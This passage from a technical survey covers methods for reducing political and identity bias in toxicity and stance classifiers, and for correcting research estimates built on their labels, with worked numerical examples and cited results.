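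The next table gives the broader results. The first two columns show the average change in probability when the researchers swapped terms in short harmless comments. The last two show the average gap in error rates between groups.

| Training method | Change after a swap, terms used in training | Change after a swap, new terms | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
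| Swapped examples added | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The penalty almost eliminated differences between the 35 terms used in training but had little effect on differences between new terms. A classifier trained with a list of current parties might therefore treat a new protest movement much as it would have without the penalty. The false positive gap halved, while the false negative gap grew by about a third.

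Overall AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964, but at the usual threshold the penalised classifier caught fewer toxic comments. With $\lambda$ at 5, it missed 83 that the standard classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the standard one had missed. In 27 of the 83, the swap changed whether the comment was toxic, as when "That's so gay" becomes "That's so straight". The experiment used networks of an older design than transformers, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

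In many political texts, swapping one group for another changes the meaning enough that the two versions should not get the same score. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) lists sentences that become less plausible when the group changes, including "Communists and dictators are desperate to get rid of god". Replacing "Communists" with "Christians" produces a sentence that hardly anyone would write, and requiring equal scores for the two could teach the classifier to ignore real differences in meaning. Restricting the penalty to plausible pairs avoids some of this. The penalty also can't correct a label that is wrong for both versions, or reduce the classifier's reliance on cues that the swap doesn't change, such as dialect or tone.

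### Hiding the group from the classifier

Adversarial training is meant to remove group information from the classifier's internal vectors. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the group from the vector that the classifier uses for its decision. The classifier is trained to label the text correctly while making the adversary fail. If the adversary does no better than chance, the classifier has little group information left to use. The method requires a group label for each text the adversary trains on, but not for texts classified later.

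The results for dialect were modest. In a 2020 experiment by Xia and colleagues, adversarial training made toxicity classifiers only slightly fairer to African American English, so Zhou and colleagues left the method out of their own comparison. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025, written in December 2020), Iftimie and Zinn found that such corrections could reduce the disparity between dialects, but their success depended heavily on how the training data was built.

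If adversarial training removed all information about the group from the vectors, the classifier would flag the same share of each group's posts, even when one group posts more abuse. Suppose 10% of one camp's posts and 20% of the other's are abusive, and the classifier flags 15% of both. It then flags at least 5.6% of the first camp's harmless posts and misses at least a quarter of the second camp's abusive ones. Training the adversary separately on abusive and harmless texts would avoid forcing the flagging rates to be equal, but it would rely on the gold labels to separate the two kinds of text.

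Viewpoint is also harder to hide from a classifier than dialect. A stance classifier needs information that distinguishes government supporters from opponents. A toxicity classifier could in principle work without it, but the words that reveal a political view often also show whom a text attacks and why.

### Training for the worst-off group

Standard training minimises the average loss, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Worst-group training, also called group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

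$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training texts in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one text. Suppose 90% of the texts are mainstream and 10% dissenting. One model has losses of 0.20 and 0.80 on the two groups, and another has 0.35 and 0.40. Standard training selects the first because its average loss is lower (0.26 against 0.355). Worst-group training selects the second because its highest group loss is lower (0.40 against 0.80).

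The formula alone does little for a large neural network, which can memorise its training texts and bring every group's loss close to zero. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) found this with BERT on a task that asks whether one sentence contradicts another. The models tended to treat words like "never" as signs of contradiction. When models were trained until they fitted the training texts almost perfectly, the formula raised accuracy on the worst group only from 65.7% to 66.4%. With training stopped early, it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.0% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

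*WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for changing or uneven data, includes a version of Civil Comments that groups comments by the identity they mention and their toxicity label. Worst-group training raised the accuracy of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 56.0% to 70.0% on its worst group. But reweighting the toxic and harmless comments, without using identity, reached 69.2% and lowered average accuracy by 2.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting the imbalance between labels.

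The problem persists in recent work. One toxicity model in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) correctly classified only 44% of harmless comments mentioning Black people, the group on which it was least accurate.

Worst-group training needs a group label for every training text, and few datasets record viewpoint. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) describes an alternative that trains the whole model normally and then retrains only its last layer on a smaller, balanced set. It achieves similar results to worst-group training, and annotators would have to label far fewer texts by viewpoint.

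Neither approach repairs biased labels, and worst-group training may reinforce them. If annotators judged dissenting comments inconsistently, the classifier's loss on those comments would stay high, and training would concentrate on reproducing those labels. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that the method had a clear advantage on toxicity data when the training labels contained no errors. *WILDS* reports a related problem with data on New York police stops, where the model performed worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians. Worst-group training did not reduce the disparities, and the researchers suspected that biased policing had made the data for those groups noisier.

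Some newer methods try to correct labels before retraining. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes one that compares each label with those of similar texts, then retrains the last layer. This can catch careless labeling errors, but it would probably miss a political bias that annotators share, because the similar texts would carry the same wrong label.

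### Penalising reliance on identity words

Another penalty targets the influence of particular words. To estimate the influence of "Muslim" on a toxicity score, a program can hide the word and measure how much the score changes, or calculate how sensitive the score is to the word's vector. Wang and colleagues added the average influence of identity words to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{debias}}$$

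where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs a list of words but no swapped sentences.

In BERT, the penalty consistently reduced gaps in false negative rates for race, gender and religion, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. The evidence is weaker for false positives, which matter most to people whose harmless posts get removed. The researchers report that the false positive gap narrowed for religion but do not claim a consistent improvement for race or gender. They also chose a separate model for each measure of fairness, so the single model a developer deploys may not achieve all the reported improvements.

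Penalizing a word's measured influence could make a model's reliance on that word harder to detect without reducing it, a risk earlier researchers had raised. Wang and colleagues tested whether their influence measures could still identify biased predictions after the training. Measures based on hiding words from the model still worked, as did most of those based on the size of the model's sensitivity to each word. Measures based on attention, the weights with which a transformer combines information from different words, became much less useful, especially when the penalty itself had used attention. Developers who use one influence measure as a training penalty should therefore use a different one to check the trained model for bias.

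The penalty applies only to listed words. A classifier that ignores the name of an opposition party could still react to its slogans, its leaders' nicknames or the angry tone of its supporters. Stance detection requires some reliance on names, because the label depends on which politician the writer supports.

### Correcting stance labels with an added network

Retraining a large language model is expensive, and outsiders can't do it when a company sells only access to the model's answers. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* proposes counterfactual augmented calibration, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a RoBERTa classifier to correct the model's labels. The classifier receives the post, the language model's stance label and its written reasons, and learns to predict the gold stance label.

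GPT-3.5 also rewrote the training posts in two ways. Take the post "I'm sick of people attacking Biden", which is negative in tone but favours Biden. One rewrite changes the wording and emotion but keeps the stance, as in "Biden deserves better than these attacks". This trains the network not to infer the label from tone. The other makes a small change that reverses both the stance and the label, as in "I'm sick of people defending Biden". Human reviewers checked 500 rewrites and judged that about 90% followed the instructions.

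The political test used tweets for and against Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. For each politician, the system recognised some share of the supporting tweets and some share of the opposing ones. The bias score is the standard deviation of these two shares, which equals half the gap between them, averaged over the three politicians.

| System | F1, Llama 2 70B | Bias, Llama 2 70B | F1, GPT-3.5 | Bias, GPT-3.5 |
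|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with worked examples | 80.8% | 11.6 | 80.9% | 6.6 |
| Added network, no rewritten posts | 84.3% | 5.8 | 83.9% | 4.4 |
| Added network, with rewritten posts | 85.0% | 2.8 | 84.2% | 3.4 |

The average gap between recognising support and recognising opposition fell from about 23 points to 6 for Llama and from about 13 to 7 for GPT-3.5. Much of the reduction came from training on labelled tweets, and the rewritten tweets narrowed the gap further. A smaller Llama model fine-tuned on the same data reached nearly the same F1 (84.8%) but had a bias score of 5.1, so the rewrites probably reduce bias more than they improve accuracy.

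The score still doesn't show which side the remaining errors disadvantage. The confusion between tone and stance also shrank by only 25% to 30%. After correction, the average gap between the two stances among posts of the same tone was still more than 30 points, so angry supporters and polite critics remain at considerable risk of misclassification.

The method needs labelled posts, preferably about the same politicians as the posts to be classified. When the researchers trained the network without posts about the politician in the test, the version without rewrites lowered GPT-3.5's average F1 from 82.2% to 79.1%, while the version with rewrites raised it to 83.8%. They did not report bias scores for this test, so it is unclear whether the correction would be as fair to a newly prominent opposition leader. For unfamiliar topics in another dataset, they reported a bias score of 7.0 with the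 correction, but gave two different starting values for GPT-3.5, 8.4 and 18.4, so the improvement could be small or large.

### Consistency training for political topics

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, published in May 2026, changes the language model itself through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. On some prompts, the judge rewards direct and useful answers. On others, it compares the answer with one left-leaning and one right-leaning example on the same topic, and gives the highest reward for framing midway between them. It multiplies that reward by a helpfulness score, so the model can't earn a high reward by refusing to answer or hedging everything.

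After training on about 1,000 prompts, the open model Qwen3-14B responded more evenly to matched requests about opposing subjects, such as gun control and gun rights. Its score for treating the two sides with similar rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. On a separate public test of whether models help both sides equally, its score rose from 82% to 98%. One language model judged the answers during training and another judged the final results, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned one judge's preferences.

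These tests measured an assistant's written answers, not its labels for other people's posts. A model could describe both parties in the same tone and still flag more of one party's harmless criticism. The training needs no human political labels, but it relies on machine-written examples to define the two sides. If the left-leaning example is more extreme than the right-leaning one, the midpoint between them moves left. The topics come mainly from American politics. A dissenter who opposes both parties may not fit anywhere on the line between the examples.

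## Corrections to a trained classifier's outputs

Many users of a classifier can't retrain it, because a company sells access only to its outputs or because nobody has suitable training labels. They can still change how they turn its scores into decisions. Researchers who need only totals or trends can leave the individual predicted labels unchanged and correct the estimates they make from them.

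### A separate threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) proposed equalising error rates by giving each group its own threshold. In the worked example, the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of harmless mainstream comments and 9% of harmless dissenting ones, and missed 15% of the abuse in both groups. A platform could raise the threshold for dissenting comments alone until it wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones, but it would then miss more of the abusive ones. The table shows the results for 900 harmless and 100 abusive dissenting comments, assuming the same bell-curve scores as the earlier comparison of thresholds.

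| Threshold for dissenting comments | Harmless comments flagged | Abusive comments missed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score as for mainstream comments | 81 (9.0%) | 15 | 51% |
| Same probability of abuse at the threshold | 40 (4.4%) | 25 | 65% |
| Same false positive rate | 27 (3.0%) | 31 | 72% |

Equalising the false positive rates prevents 54 wrong flags on harmless comments but lets through 16 more abusive ones. This helps the people who wrote the harmless comments and harms the people whom abusive dissenters attack. The platform could also equalise the rates by lowering the mainstream threshold until the classifier wrongly flagged 9% of harmless mainstream comments too, but that would add 54 wrong flags without helping any dissenter.

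No pair of thresholds equalises both error rates here, because the classifier is worse at telling abusive from harmless text in dissenting comments than in mainstream ones. To match both rates in the bottom row, the platform would have to lower the mainstream threshold slightly and then ignore about a fifth of the mainstream flags at random.

Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit, automates the search by trying every combination of thresholds and keeping the best one that meets a chosen fairness criterion. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns that meeting the criterion exactly often lowers accuracy considerably. The size of the loss depends on the measure. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), optimising thresholds lowered the worst-off group's accuracy by 13.3 points but its balanced accuracy, which the optimiser was set to maximise, by only 3.2 points. *Trade-offs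 Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a milder method that applies a group-specific rule only to scores near the threshold.

### Facebook's case against equal error rates

Researchers at Facebook rejected equal error rates as a goal. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, begin with the harm that each kind of mistake does. If missing an abusive post is $c$ times as bad as removing a harmless one, the total harm is lowest when the platform removes every post whose probability of being abusive exceeds

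$$\frac{1}{1+c}$$

For spam, a platform might decide that a wrong removal is ten times as bad as a miss. Then $c$ is 0.1, and the platform should remove only posts with at least a 91% chance of being spam. The formula doesn't depend on how common violations are in a group. If mistakes do equal harm in both groups, the same probability cut-off should apply to both, even if their error rates differ as a result.

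This argument does not support a shared score cut-off, because the same score can mean different things in different groups. In the worked example, a comment at the shared cut-off has a 28% chance of being abusive if it is mainstream and a 14% chance if it is dissenting. The shared cut-off therefore weights a missed abusive comment 2.6 times as heavily as a wrong flag in the mainstream group, and 6.3 times as heavily in the dissenting group. Setting the cut-off at a 28% chance of abuse in both groups gives the middle row of the table.

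Bakalar and colleagues accept that mistakes can do unequal harm and leave that judgement to the people who set a platform's policy. Equal false positive rates (the bottom row) would minimise harm if a wrong flag on a dissenting comment were about one and a half times as bad as one on a mainstream comment. Someone who thinks that silencing critics damages public debate more than silencing supporters does might accept that figure. The calculation also depends on the gold labels. If annotators had mistaken harsh criticism for abuse, the probabilities would be too high for dissenting comments and the platform would remove too many of them.

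### The system has to know the group

To apply a group threshold, a platform must assign each comment to a group. Few platforms know their users' politics, so most would have to infer them from posts, contacts or reading habits. A government looking for dissenters could demand the resulting list, or a hacker could steal it. Some users would also end up in the wrong group.

Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, proved that such a correction still narrows the gaps in error rates when some of the group labels used to set it are wrong, provided two conditions hold. Among people with the same true group and gold label, mistakes in the group labels must be unrelated to the classifier's output. The shares of mislabelled people in the two groups must also add up to less than 100%. If either condition fails, the correction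 can make the classifier more biased.

Their proof assumes that the system knows each person's true group once it is in use, as an employer might know an applicant's gender. A platform that guesses users' politics doesn't meet this assumption. It would probably also break the independence condition, since the guess and the toxicity score would be based on the same words. If the platform recognised dissenters who write calm policy arguments but not those who write angrily, it would give the more lenient threshold mainly to people whose comments it was unlikely to flag anyway.

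Grouping comments by their content avoids profiling the people who wrote them. *Your fairness may vary* (2021), a study of toxicity classifiers, grouped comments by whether they mentioned religion, race or gender. A platform could similarly use a stance classifier to find comments that oppose the government and apply the higher, more lenient threshold to those. But the stance classifier's mistakes would affect which comments the platform removed, and abusive users could add a line of criticism of the government to qualify for the higher threshold.

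A group threshold can also fail to address the cause of a gap. In Wang and Song's tests, the false flags on sentences about gay people came largely from reclaimed slurs and from words with a second, harmless meaning. Raising the threshold for every text about gay people would clear some of those sentences but also let through abuse that involves neither. If a political gap arises only because dissenters write angrily more often, a higher threshold for dissenters would let more of their angry texts through while the classifier still penalised anger in everyone else's.

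### Combining partisan classifiers

Feng and colleagues tried a correction that doesn't require group labels. They combined the versions of RoBERTa they had further pretrained on left-leaning and right-leaning text into a partisan ensemble, hoping each would supply a perspective the others lacked. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Hate speech, smaller set | Hate speech, larger set | Misinformation |
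|---|---|---|---|
| Average partisan classifier | 88.58 | 89.83 | 87.24 |
| Best partisan classifier | 88.78 | 90.19 | 88.61 |
| RoBERTa without partisan pretraining | 88.74 | 90.26 | 88.80 |
| Partisan ensemble | 90.21 | 91.84 | 90.88 |

The ensemble beat the best single classifier by 1.4 to 2.1 points. The paper's comparison excludes the unmodified RoBERTa when choosing the best single model, although it outperformed every partisan model on two of the three tasks. Including it reduces the ensemble's advantage only slightly.

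The main results compare the ensemble with single models rather than with an equally large ensemble of non-partisan models, so they can't show that political variety caused the gain. Combining models usually helps whatever their politics, just as a majority vote corrects annotators' independent mistakes. An ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models, fine-tuned from different random starting points, might have gained as much.

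The main results also don't break down the ensemble's errors by target group or news outlet. Higher overall accuracy doesn't imply smaller gaps between them. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 11% of texts from each of two equally large groups, and an ensemble is wrong on 6% of the first group's texts and 13% of the second's. The overall error rate falls from 11% to 9.5%, but the second group's error rate rises, and the two groups now differ by seven points. The ensemble members also learned from the same gold labels, so voting can't remove a bias they all acquired from annotators.

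### Choosing whose judgement to predict

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) train one model, rather than averaging several, to predict how each annotator would rate a text. The person who deploys it then chooses a panel, such as six liberals and six conservatives, whose predicted ratings determine the label.

The data came from 17,280 annotators, five of whom rated each of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Each annotator also reported their race, gender, political affiliation and other traits. To predict an annotator's rating, the model combines a vector for the comment, from a transformer pretrained on tweets, with vectors for the annotator and the groups they belong to. Recommendation systems use a similar method to predict how a particular viewer would rate a film. For a new comment, the program draws 100 juries of annotators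 that fit the chosen composition, averages the predicted ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages. It also reports how much the juries' verdicts varied and can find the smallest change in composition that would reverse the outcome.

Predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same prediction. A version that knew annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81. Group membership accounted for less than a third of the improvement, so reserving a jury seat for "a conservative" leaves much of that juror's judgement undetermined. This is a reason to model individuals, as Gordon and colleagues do, and to draw many juries instead of one.

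The per-annotator model that Muhumuza and colleagues tried on HateXplain was less successful, but it had much less to learn from, with only three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries of 12, and analysed 16 of those juries. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the representation they had among the dataset's annotators, but hardly changed the shares of liberals and conservatives. The juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on about 14% of comments, and differed more often where the original annotators had disagreed.

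Some of that 14% may come from differences between the two models rather than from the choice of jurors. The standard classifier and the jury model would probably have given different results on some comments even if the jury had matched the dataset's annotators. Running the jury model with the moderators' juries and again with juries that match the annotators would isolate the effect of the moderators' choices. An experiment on political bias would change only the jurors' politics.

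The choice of jurors can determine whether a political post is flagged. A jury of seven of the governor's supporters and five opponents would flag the earlier post accusing the governor of lying, while a jury of five supporters and seven opponents would leave it up. Unlike majority voting, a jury model makes the composition visible and easy to change, but someone still has to justify it.

In the basic design, the developer or platform chooses the jury's composition. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that it could deliberately exclude a relevant group, or blame "the jury" for decisions that remain its own responsibility. They recommend publishing the composition, involving the affected communities in choosing it, and letting outsiders try other panels. Those safeguards would be weakest where a government controls the platform. The method also can't include people who never labelled anything.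 Annotators who openly oppose an authoritarian government may be hard to recruit, and recording their views could endanger them if the data leaked.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

A platform can also let the classifier decide only the clear cases. In Bakalar and colleagues' bullying example, the system automatically removes the most obvious violations and uses its scores to select other posts for human review. This requires two thresholds. The table applies the higher and lower thresholds from the earlier comparison to the worked example.

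| | Mainstream | Dissenting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, removed automatically | 8 | 30 |
| Harmless, sent to a reviewer | 68 | 150 |
| Harmless, left alone | 824 | 720 |
| Abusive, removed automatically | 70 | 70 |
| Abusive, sent to a reviewer | 24 | 24 |
| Abusive, left alone | 6 | 6 |

If the reviewers made no mistakes, wrong removals would fall from 27 to 8 in the mainstream group and from 81 to 30 in the dissenting group. Missed abuse would fall from 15 to 6 in both groups. They would have to read 266 of the 2,000 comments, or 13%.

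The remaining errors are the classifier's high-confidence errors, which no reviewer sees. After review, the platform is 3.7 times as likely to remove a harmless dissenting comment as a harmless mainstream one, up from three times before. Review works best when a classifier gives lower scores to the texts it gets wrong, which biased classifiers often fail to do. If a model has learned to associate a word strongly with abuse, it will also give a high score to a comment that quotes the word in protest.

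Reviewing a random sample of the confident decisions would expose this problem. Of the 100 dissenting comments removed automatically in the example, 30 are harmless, so a random sample of 20 would include about six mistakes. The reviewers should not see the classifier's verdict first, because the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment readily adopted a model's suggestions. Reviewers may also share a political bias. If they do, sending them more dissenting comments won't help the commenters.

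A jury model provides another way to select posts for review. A standard classifier might predict with high confidence that most annotators would call a post toxic, while a jury model predicts that nearly all the government's opponents would call it acceptable. Sending posts with such predicted splits to reviewers would catch some political disputes that an ordinary confidence score does not reveal.

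### Correcting a total

Researchers who use labels as data often need only the share of abusive comments in a group, and they can estimate it without knowing which labels are wrong. The share $f$ that the classifier flags depends on the share $p$ that is really abusive, by the formula given earlier for removals. Solving that formula for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{f-\text{FPR}}{\text{recall}-\text{FPR}}$$

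In the worked example, the classifier flags 11.2% of mainstream comments and 16.6% of dissenting ones, which makes dissenters look considerably more abusive. With each group's own error rates, the estimates are

$$\frac{0.112-0.03}{0.85-0.03}=0.10 \qquad \frac{0.166-0.09}{0.85-0.09}=0.10$$

and the difference disappears. The correction doesn't restore any wrongly removed comment. It also depends on error rates that researchers have to estimate from hand-labelled texts, and it magnifies mistakes in those estimates when recall is not much higher than the false positive rate.

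Correcting both groups' results with the same pair of error rates widens the false gap between them from 5.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The false positive rate for the two groups together is 6%, and with that figure the formula gives 6.6% for mainstream comments and 13.4% for dissenting ones.

### Why regressions need more

A regression relates the labels to several variables at once, such as a comment's viewpoint, length and number of likes. The classifier's error rates may vary with every one of these, so a researcher can't correct the result with a few separate rates. Even random error can exaggerate a relationship in a logistic regression, or in a linear regression with more than one explanatory variable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that many researchers expect misclassification only to weaken the relationships they find, which is true of random error in a linear regression with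 one explanatory variable.

Few researchers correct their estimates for misclassification. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies published between 2013 and 2021 and found that 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one used a correction method.

Their own method, maximum likelihood adjustment, includes the classifier's mistakes in the statistical model. Let $y$ be a comment's true label, $w$ the classifier's label and $x$ the other variables. When toxicity is the outcome, the probability of the label that the researcher observes is

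$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_{y\in\{0,1\}} P(w \mid y, x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the regression that the researcher wants. The factor before it is an error model, which describes how often the classifier flags harmless and abusive comments with given characteristics. Researchers know both $y$ and $w$ for a sample of comments that they label by hand. For the rest, the method weights each possible true label by its probability. It estimates the two factors together. In the worked example, the error model would estimate each group's false positive rate, and the regression would show no difference in abuse between the groups.

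The researchers tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 texts, 100 to 400 of them labelled by hand. In one simulation, a 74% accurate classifier measured an explanatory variable, and its errors were related to the outcome. Using its labels directly gave an effect with the wrong sign. The right effect was recovered by both maximum likelihood adjustment and multiple imputation, which treats the unknown true labels as missing data and fills them in many times. When systematic errors affected the outcome itself, only maximum likelihood adjustment worked. A method that relied on the classifier's overall error rates was unsuitable in both situations.

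The adjustment works only if the error model includes whatever the errors depend on. A researcher who lets the error rates vary with viewpoint but not with dialect could still mistake a dialect bias for a difference in abuse.

### When the standard correction doubles the error

Yue and Vance's October 2026 study measured what happens when researchers leave such a variable out. They asked whether replies get more toxic deeper in a conversation. Toxicity in the Civil Comments posts falls by 0.12 percentage points per reply level according to the crowd's labels, but rises by 0.93 points according to Claude Haiku's.

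The rise comes mainly from Haiku over-flagging comments that contain "you", which is more common deeper in a thread. Rewriting "you" in the third person in a sample of conversations removed 67% of the distortion. Showing Haiku the comment being answered increased the distortion, as did telling it that addressing someone is not toxic in itself. Asking Haiku for a rating from 0 to 100, and flagging only as many comments as the crowd did, removed about two thirds of the distortion, but toxicity still rose.

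The usual correction for a trend divides it by recall minus the false positive rate, which would undo the shrinking that random errors cause. Haiku flagged about 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the harmless ones, a difference of 0.46. Dividing the false rise by 0.46 more than doubles it, to 2.02 points per level. The correction magnified the false trend for the same reason that the pooled rates widened the false gap between viewpoints. It moved the result further from the crowd's in 56% of the 441 combinations of classifier, dataset and trend.

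High agreement with human labels would not have ruled out the problem. Yue and Vance prove that a classifier in almost perfect agreement with the crowd, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9, could still produce any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. A few thousand errors are enough to create a trend if they fall in the right places, and kappa does not depend on where they fall.

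### Correcting with a random sample

Design-based methods avoid having to model the errors. Researchers hand-label a random sample in which they know each comment's probability $\pi_i$ of selection, and use it to correct the classifier's total. With $N$ comments, classifier labels $\hat y_i$, human labels $y_i$ and a sample $S$, the estimated share of abusive comments is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i + \sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{\pi_i}\right]$$

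The classifier flagged 166 of the 1,000 dissenting comments. Suppose researchers label a random 200 of the 1,000, so that $\pi_i$ is 0.2, and find 16 wrong flags and three missed comments. The sample contains 13 flags too many, which corresponds to 65 in the whole group, so the corrected total is 101, or 10.1%. The estimate varies from sample to sample, but it is right on average whatever the classifier's errors depend on, including features nobody thought to measure. The same correction works for a trend if researchers weight each comment by its influence on the slope.

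Two established versions, design-based supervised learning (DSL) and prediction-powered inference (PPI++), choose the comments to hand-label uniformly at random. Yue and Vance developed a third, Threadsafe, which favours comments that strongly affect the result and whose labels are hard to predict. It still draws at least a tenth of each later round uniformly at random, so that comments the model is confidently wrong about can also be selected.

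In simulated audits, Threadsafe's 95% intervals contained the crowd's result about 95% of the time with as few as 250 human labels. In the worst cases, DSL's intervals contained it in 79% of audits and PPI++'s in 55%. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, Threadsafe's intervals were about a quarter narrower than DSL's. A thousand labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

Comparing toxicity across political viewpoints would take more work than comparing it across reply levels. Software can count how deep a reply is, but a person or a second classifier has to judge a comment's viewpoint, and the classifier would make errors. If it tended to label abusive comments as dissenting, correcting only the toxicity labels would leave a false difference in toxicity between viewpoints. Researchers would have to hand-label both viewpoint and toxicity in the sample.

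All these corrections also depend on the human labels being correct. If annotators wrongly labeled 50 of the 900 harmless dissenting comments as abusive, a larger sample would bring the estimate closer to an incorrect figure of 15% and narrow the interval around it.
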